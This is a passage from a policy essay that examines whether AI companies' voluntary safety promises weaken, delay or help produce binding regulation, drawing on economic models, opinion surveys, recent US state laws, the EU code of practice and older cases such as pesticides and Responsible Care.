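| Benefit minus cost | 20 | 23 | 48.5 |

The public breaks even if the promise is worth about 44. If the promise is worth less, the public would have been better off relying on the chance of getting the law.

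The bottom row shows why people can disagree about whether forestalling is good for society. With a promise worth 30, the public loses 12 in expected benefits and the companies save 15, so the total rises by 3. An economist who adds up everyone's gains and losses would count this as a small improvement, but someone worried about engineered diseases would not, because the people exposed to the danger lose while the companies gain. The consumers in Maxwell and his co-authors' model would have rejected such a promise and campaigned, but real people may overestimate what a promise is worth.

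A promise has to be worth more when kept if companies sometimes break it. If it is worth 60 when kept and nothing when broken, companies have to keep it about 74% of the time for the public to break even. The promise also has to be worth more if the law was likely to pass. If the promise reduced the law's chance from 80% to 55%, the same drop of 25 points, it would have to be worth about 83.

### Delay

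A promise can also harm the public by postponing a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how companies, a regulator, and activists who can organise boycotts respond to each other over time. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. These delays can begin before any company makes a promise, because the regulator has a reason to wait if companies may solve the problem themselves, and companies have a reason to wait if the regulator may never act.

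The model also predicts that activists gain and companies lose when no regulator is active, because companies restrain themselves to avoid or end boycotts. When a regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to avoid regulation, and activists end up worse off than if they could not pressure companies directly. By this reasoning, AI campaigners have most to gain from demanding company promises where legislators are unlikely to act, and may harm their own cause by demanding them where a bill has a real chance of passing.

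Suppose the law in the worked example is certain to pass and brings its benefits of 150 evenly over ten years, or 15 a year. A promise worth 60 over the same period brings 6 a year. If the promise persuades legislators to wait two years, the public loses 9 each year, or 18 in total, whereas the same promise made the public better off when the law was unlikely to pass.

### What happens when a whole industry acts

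These models assume that voluntary action reduces the demand for laws. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this assumption with experiments on how three groups that press for environmental laws respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. The groups were voters, government officials, and activists reached with the help of Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation.

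Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The result for officials may matter most for legislation, because officials help decide which problems legislators take up.

A company that only wants to avoid a strict law may see little reason to pay for a more ambitious programme if a modest one is enough to weaken demand for the law. In the worked example, the companies gain as much from a promise worth 30 to the public as from one worth 60.

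A safety promise made by every leading AI laboratory protects careful companies from losing business to careless ones, which is why OpenAI proposed shared limits in November 2026. But if people react to AI promises as they did to the environmental programmes, a promise with full participation is also the most likely to reduce support for a law.

The experiment differs from the AI case because its respondents learned that companies had acted, not merely promised to. AI companies have often done less than they promised. In Wang and colleagues' assessment, the signers of the White House commitments earned only about half the available points on average. Respondents who knew of such a shortfall might have been less reassured, but people who hear only the announcement may assume that the companies will keep their promises.

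The laws in the experiment also went much further than the companies had. One was a complete ban on neonics, a group of insecticides, according to *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Malhotra and colleagues showed that modest action can reduce support for drastic laws, but not that it reduces support for a law that would only require companies to do what they had already done or promised. Their results are most relevant to AI proposals that go well beyond the Seoul promise, such as bans on superintelligence or government licensing.

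### When corporate action raises support

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, describe two ways that a change in corporate practice could affect support for a law. People might want the law less because companies seem to be handling the matter, or want it more because the companies' action makes them see the matter as one that needs regulation. They were interested in practices that people disagree about politically, such as sustainable forestry and selling eggs from cage-free hens, and ran two studies to test whether a change in corporate practice affected support for legislation that would make the practice compulsory.

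They found that announcing such a change can increase support for a law, though the effect depended on respondents' political views. They suggested that legislators might mention companies' endorsements when explaining a bill to the public. Supporters of SB 1047 similarly told Californians that OpenAI had already agreed to most of what the bill required.

Dana and Nadler's studies are the closer comparison for the safety-washing charge in two respects. Dana and Nadler asked about laws with the same content as the companies' announcements, and their respondents reacted to an announcement, which is all that most people hear about an AI promise. But battery cages don't raise fears of catastrophe as AI does, and people may be quicker to accept reassurance about a danger they find frightening and hard to understand.

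The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article calls the research contradictory, but it also notes that support fell after action by an entire industry, while commitments by individual companies increased it moderately. The difference makes sense if people consider what a law would still change. After one company acts, a law would still change its competitors' behavior, but there seems to be less for it to change once the whole industry has acted.

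If this explanation is right, the effect of an AI promise depends partly on how it is presented. A politician could present the Seoul commitments as the industry taking responsibility, which might reduce support for a law. A campaigner could argue that a law is needed because some signers never published a safety framework and companies such as DeepSeek never signed.

Companies may act voluntarily for reasons other than forestalling regulation. Dana and Nadler cite research suggesting that some adopt stricter measures than the law requires, hoping to provoke tougher regulation that will cost their rivals more. Regulators may also demand more from a company that has shown it can do more. A company that promises to test its models and then does so, for example, will find it harder to argue that testing is impossible.

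Evidence from Switzerland supports the view that voluntary action can forestall regulation. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer concluded in 2021 that voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure to regulate what companies do abroad. Their study is listed on NRP 73's web page for a Swiss research project, *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives*. Business conduct abroad is in one way a closer comparison to AI safety than cage-free eggs are, because people can rarely see for themselves what a company does in another country or inside its laboratory.

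### Do Americans trust AI companies to regulate themselves?

Surveys do not show many Americans content to leave AI safety to the companies, which suggests that the companies' promises have not reassured the public. In August 2023, a few weeks after the first White House commitments, Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, had commissioned the poll from YouGov. The institute's later survey, *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, found that more than three-quarters of respondents preferred compulsory safety measures and government oversight.

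The most detailed recent figures come from two surveys in June 2026 by AIPI and the polling company Verasight, which each sponsored their own research. AIPI questioned 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, just before the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Verasight questioned 1,690 adults later in the month.

In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Democrats and Republicans differed little on most of the safety questions. Answers varied more by age, and only 50% of voters under 35 chose required review.

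AIPI paired most of its options with the strongest objection to each, which is fairer than asking people whether they want AI to be safe. Some of the wording still favoured regulation. The option for mandatory standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while the option for no regulation placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Respondents preferred mandatory standards by 78% to 8%.

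Nearly three times as many people chose voluntary review as chose no regulation, and support for the compulsory option was 13 points lower when the alternative was voluntary review. This could mean that a voluntary scheme draws some people away from binding rules. But the comparison is rough, because AIPI asked about standards in one question and about review before release in the other.

AIPI also found that support for drastic measures depends heavily on the alternative. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's had 63% support when the only other choice was no regulation, but only 21% when the other choice was mandatory standards. A moderate law can evidently draw voters away from a strict one, and Hashim feared that Anthropic's draft federal bill might have the same effect in Congress.

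In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of adults supported making companies publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and the same share supported independent review before deployment. These figures are probably too high, because every respondent was counted as either for or against. AIPI let people say they were unsure and found 71% in favour of compulsory testing before release.

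Verasight's question about motives is more relevant to the charge of safety-washing. When asked about regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43% of American respondents said the companies had designed them mainly to benefit themselves, 9% said mainly to protect the public, 15% said both equally, and 33% were not sure. The public may be even more suspicious of promises that nobody can enforce than of these proposed regulations, but Verasight did not ask about promises.

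Many people have no settled view of particular disputes. When Verasight asked whether the US government or Anthropic was better placed to judge whether a model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion, 30% trusted the government more, and 14% trusted Anthropic more. People without an opinion could be open to persuasion by either side.

### Who makes the rules, and what the rules are for

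A larger academic study suggests that people care less about who writes the rules than those surveys imply. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. This method lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters when people must weigh several at once.

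People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They chose rules written by governments only about 3 points more often than rules written by technology firms. Respondents in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred governments, those in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred the firms. For AI in the workplace, respondents had no clear preference overall.

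The effects of the features can roughly be added together, so on average people should choose a safety proposal written by technology firms about 9 points more often than an innovation proposal written by a government. This is better for company promises than the American polls suggest. A company that convinces people its promise is really about safety may satisfy many of them, even if they would have preferred a government to write it.

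However, Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask whether anyone could enforce the proposals. A respondent who chose rules written by technology firms may have imagined that a court would apply them.

Their data also cast doubt on the idea that promises weaken support for laws by making people trust companies. People who trusted technology firms were no less likely to want AI regulated, once the researchers accounted for other attitudes, including how risky people thought AI was. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) likewise found that the effect of trust in companies on support for AI rules depended on whether the analysis included perceived risk.

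One possible explanation is that trust matters mainly because it makes AI seem less dangerous. If so, a promise could weaken support for a law even among people who still distrust the company, as long as it convinced them that somebody had the danger under control. Polls about trust would miss this effect.

Polls would also not detect a drop in campaigning. In the forestalling model, voluntary action can head off a law if consumers decide it is no longer worth campaigning for, even if they still support it. A voter can tell a pollster that AI companies need mandatory standards and never mention the subject to a member of Congress. Large majorities have favoured federal rules since 2023 without getting them, so public attitudes are probably not the main obstacle. If promises are holding back legislation, they are more likely doing so through officials and organised campaigners, whom the polls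 did not cover separately.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have tested how AI safety promises affect support for laws, though one would not be hard to design. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen group of respondents about the Seoul promise and tell another group nothing, then ask both groups how much they support a law with the same requirements and how much they support a stricter one. They could tell a third group about the promise and how many signers had kept it. Including legislators' staff would make the results more useful, since they know more about the subject and have more influence over bills.

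The answers from the third group would show whether critics can undo the effect of a promise by exposing it. In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, Kolcava (2022) ran a survey experiment with 2,112 people and found that accusations of greenwashing shifted their attitudes but changed their policy preferences only modestly. He concluded that short-term changes in public support for regulation were unlikely to restrain companies' conduct. Critics who convince the public that an AI company is safety-washing may therefore damage its reputation without making a law much more likely.

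## How voluntary promises have become law

Some voluntary promises lead to laws instead of displacing them. Little more than two years after the Seoul summit, California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws requiring large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, which is much of what the companies had promised there. An EU code of practice covers the same subjects in more detail. If these rules exist partly because of the promises, the fifth premise of the safety-washing charge, that less binding law resulted, is harder to defend. But a promise may also weaken a law it helps to pass, if legislators only require what companies already do.

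### How a promise can prepare a law

Legislators can take the wording of a law from a voluntary promise. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". New York, Illinois and the sponsors of a federal bill have since copied that definition word for word. AI companies originated this kind of document, and several had published one before any statute required it.

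A promise can also show that a measure is practical. Twelve companies have written safety frameworks, so it is hard to argue that writing one is impossible. A promise can also make a law cheaper for the companies that kept their word. To use invented numbers, if writing and following a framework costs 10 a year, a company that already spends 8 on one would pay only 2 more under a law, while a competitor that had published nothing would pay the full 10. The first company might welcome the law, but it would lose the freedom to drop its framework later, and that freedom may be worth more to it than 2.

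A law's supporters can cite both kept and broken promises to argue for it. In one sentence of SB 53, California's legislators wrote that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". New York's legislators put almost the same sentence in their law. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release about SB 53, that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field.

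The reasons legislators give for a law don't prove what caused it. Wiener introduced SB 1047 three months before the Seoul summit, and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act five months before it, so both already wanted binding rules. The Seoul promise probably influenced what the later laws required more than whether anyone proposed them.

Shaffer and Pollack describe two ways in which binding (hard) and nonbinding (soft) law can complement each other. A nonbinding text can lead to a later binding one, or it can fill in the details of an existing binding law. They expect the two to work together like this when the most powerful parties broadly agree about who should gain and lose. When those parties disagree, each tends to promote the instrument that suits it and use it to undercut the other's.

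One example is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified crops. The United States relied on the trade rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), while the EU favoured a biosafety treaty that gave countries more room to refuse imports. They also fought over the voluntary standards of the Codex Alimentarius, an international food standards body. Governments bargained harder over these standards once WTO rules had given them legal weight.

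Once a state can fine a company for breaking its own AI safety framework, the company has a reason to write a vaguer one. Anthropic and xAI both dropped specific commitments within six months of SB 53 taking effect in January 2026. Anthropic blamed competition and xAI gave no reason, so the law may not have influenced either decision. But the incentive will grow as more states pass similar laws.

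### The European code of practice

In Europe, the binding law came first, and the code of practice fills in the details of the AI Act's broad duties. The code's chapter on safety and security closely resembles the Seoul promise. Signatories write a safety framework, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and agree to go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within that level. Each company still proposes its own limits, but it must send its framework to the European AI Office, which can challenge the framework.

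The code is stricter than the Seoul commitments about outside evaluation. CSIS explains that signatories must bring in independent evaluators unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Industry complained that this went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to someone's health. It covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

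The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models whether or not they have signed the code. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

It is hard to say how much of the code came from the promises companies made in Seoul. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that the code overlaps a great deal with the frameworks companies had published, but it attributes this to "coevolution", with governments and companies influencing each other. Many of the same people also worked on several texts. Bengio had campaigned for SB 1047 before he worked on the code, and the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped lead another of the code's groups while co-writing the report on frontier AI that Governor Newsom had commissioned. CSIS also notes that most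 of the American state bills took their computing threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which was binding. The companies' promises were therefore one source among several.

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside assessments and the security of model weights. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which goes beyond the Seoul promise.

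California also added whistleblower protections and a duty to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But Wiener's office stressed that the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

New York soon used it as one, although its legislature had already passed a stricter bill in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", much as SB 1047 would have done. It would also have required them to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30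 million for later ones.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. In March 2026 she signed the amendments, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

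The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the first version with a text that mostly repeats California's. It drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and the rule on test records, and sets maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law at the developers' expense. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

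Copying California weakened the RAISE Act in some respects but broadened the harms it covers. The original covered harm to at least 100 people, while the new version covers risks to more than 50 and includes models that escape their developer's control. However, the law now identifies large developers by revenue instead of computing spending, so fewer qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A laboratory that spends heavily on training but sells little could avoid the main duties.

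Illinois started from the same text and made it stricter. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of these developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which passed the state House unanimously.

The wording of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audits will work from 2028:

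1. The developer hires an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets access to the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, and describes any significant failures.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

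The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that these audits check whether companies follow their own standards. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass easily, while one with an ambitious framework might fail.

| | Seoul promise | EU code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
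| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Follow and send to regulators | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow, from 2028 |
| Holding back a dangerous model | Yes, above the company's own threshold | Yes, above the company's own limit | Only if the company's framework requires it | Only if the company's framework requires it | Only if the company's framework requires it |
| Outside checks | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Yearly audit from 2028 |
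| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | None | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

### The promise that the states left out

The three states wrote the duty to have a safety framework into law, but not the promise to stop. The meaning of "threshold" also changed. At Seoul, it marked the risks a company would consider "intolerable", as Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains. In the state laws, companies use thresholds to identify whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. They must describe how they reduce such risks and how they review the results when deciding whether to release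 the model. A company whose framework requires only a further review can comply by holding one.

In this respect the state laws require less than the promise. But they make it harder for a company to weaken its framework quietly, as Zhu found several had done, because the company has to publish a justification for any significant change.

### Do promises limit the laws that follow?

CSIS compared nine texts on frontier AI, six of them state bills, and found that the strictest bills had failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that duty. California's legislators added a requirement for outside evaluations to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before passing the bill. CSIS suggests that the final version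 of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with other states quickly moving towards it.

Critics can use this to support a subtler version of the fifth premise. If legislators treat the companies' promises as a guide to what the industry will accept, companies can keep future laws weak by promising little. A signer could then get much of what it wanted even if a law passed.

But the pattern could also arise because safety frameworks place little burden on companies, which would then readily promise to write them and have little reason to fight laws that require them. Legislators might have passed the same modest laws if nobody had promised anything. To show that the promises weakened the laws, critics would need evidence that legislators would otherwise have gone further. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, even after the Seoul commitments. Newsom vetoed it, but he did not argue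 that promises had made it unnecessary.

EU law is also evidence against the idea that voluntary promises set a ceiling on later regulation. Many of the same companies had made the same Seoul promise, yet the EU has larger fines, covers more kinds of risk, and kept a version of the commitment to stop. The comparison is imperfect because the EU had settled on the AI Act before Seoul. Still, it suggests that the strength of a law depends more on local politics than on the wording of a promise.

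Other US states have not treated SB 53 as the limit either. Illinois adopted the kind of outside check that California had removed. In May 2026 a sponsor of the RAISE Act introduced a further bill that would direct regulators to set minimum standards for safety frameworks, which companies can currently make as weak as they like (New York State Senate, 2026). The standards would have to "prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", a requirement that would restore part of what New York had dropped two months earlier.

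In July, members of Congress proposed something similar for the whole country. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) reuses much of California's wording but would add yearly compliance audits and federal minimum requirements for frameworks. It would also license independent organisations to assess whether the very largest developers had reduced catastrophic risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh them. The sponsors of these bills could build on a modest law, but so far only Illinois has enacted such an addition.

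### When no law follows

In 2023 the White House described its voluntary commitments as a first step towards binding rules. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a law requiring AI companies to keep them. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits.

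State laws may partly fill the gap. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states with frontier AI laws make up about 40% of the American AI market, enough to create a national standard in practice, according to Capitol News Illinois. But Congress could override these laws, and the draft Great American AI Act would do so for three years.

Shaffer and Pollack would expect hard and soft law to compete in a disagreement like this. CSIS reports that the Trump administration has favoured a voluntary federal scheme for testing models and, in December 2025, ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws. If Congress displaced the state laws without replacing their duties, the companies' promises would again be unenforceable. Illinois has guarded against a milder version of this problem. It will let a developer follow federal rules instead of its own only if those rules include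 audits at least as strict.

Canada's government published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023 to fill the gap until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a bill the government had introduced in June 2022. The code remained in place after the bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session.

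The code may have made the bill seem less urgent, but Parliament had gone 15 months without passing the bill before the code existed, and the immediate cause of the bill's death was unrelated to AI. Canada's experience is therefore poor evidence that voluntary promises crowd out law. It does show that a temporary promise can become a long-term substitute for law without anyone planning it.

### Three older cases

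The American chemical industry adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Its main trade association required members to take part but did not punish those that ignored the programme's codes. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the environmental records of members and non-members and found that members improved more slowly.

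Congress still ordered new regulations on chemical accidents in 1990, and the federal workplace safety agency issued a binding standard for handling dangerous chemicals in 1992. Bhopal and later accidents in the United States explain these rules better than Responsible Care does. Responsible Care seems to have made little difference, which fits the first premise of the safety-washing charge quite well, but it did not stop the government from regulating.

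The rules on trade in pesticides are a better example of a voluntary scheme that became law. In the 1980s many countries were importing pesticides that other governments had banned or severely restricted, often without knowing about the restrictions. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted a voluntary code of conduct in 1985. In 1989, it and the UN Environment Programme added a procedure called prior informed consent. The two agencies sent governments information about listed chemicals, asked whether they would accept imports, and circulated the answers. Exporting countries were expected to respect any refusal.

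In 1992 governments at the Rio Earth Summit set a target of full participation in the procedure by 2000, possibly through a binding treaty. After years of experience had shown them that the procedure could work, they adopted the Rotterdam Convention in 1998, and it took effect in 2004. But the treaty kept the limits of the voluntary scheme. It does not ban any chemical, and because its members add chemicals by consensus, a few countries have repeatedly blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos. As with SB 53, turning a promise into law made it enforceable but not much more ambitious.

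Human rights treaties show that making a promise legally binding may achieve little by itself. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) studied government repression from 1976 to 1999 and found that governments often ratified these treaties as window dressing, and that their conduct sometimes became worse afterwards. Yet the treaties also gave activists a standard to cite, and countries with stronger links to international campaign groups tended to improve. The treaties were binding from the start but gave outsiders little power to enforce them. A state AI law could likewise achieve little if no attorney general ever enforced it.

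The pesticide scheme had two advantages over Responsible Care. UN agencies, not the industry, ran it, and an importing country could see when a chemical it had refused arrived at its ports and had a clear interest in complaining. AI safety promises are harder to check from outside. The Illinois audits may help if the auditors are willing to report failures by the companies that pay them.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

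Examples like these show that a promise can lead to law, but not how often. People tend to remember the cases with striking outcomes. Suppose 20 of 100 voluntary promises led to laws. If historians wrote about 15 of those 20, but only 5 of the 80 that did not, then 75% of the well-known promises would have led to laws, although the true rate was 20%. A critic who collected only notorious failures would underestimate the rate.

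Even the true rate would show what the promises achieved only if it were compared with how often legislators passed laws on similar problems where nobody had promised anything. If 20% of promises led to laws, and legislators also passed laws on 20% of those other problems, the promises would have made no difference on average. If legislators passed laws on 40% of them, the promises might have crowded out law.

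The answer also depends on how long the promises are tracked. The voluntary consent procedure for pesticides took nine years to become a treaty, so anyone judging it after five would have called it a failure. California passed SB 53 only 16 months after the Seoul summit, but most of the governments represented there have not yet made the companies' promises binding. A fair study would start with every promise made in a given year, including forgotten ones, and follow them for a decade or more alongside similar problems on which nobody promised anything.
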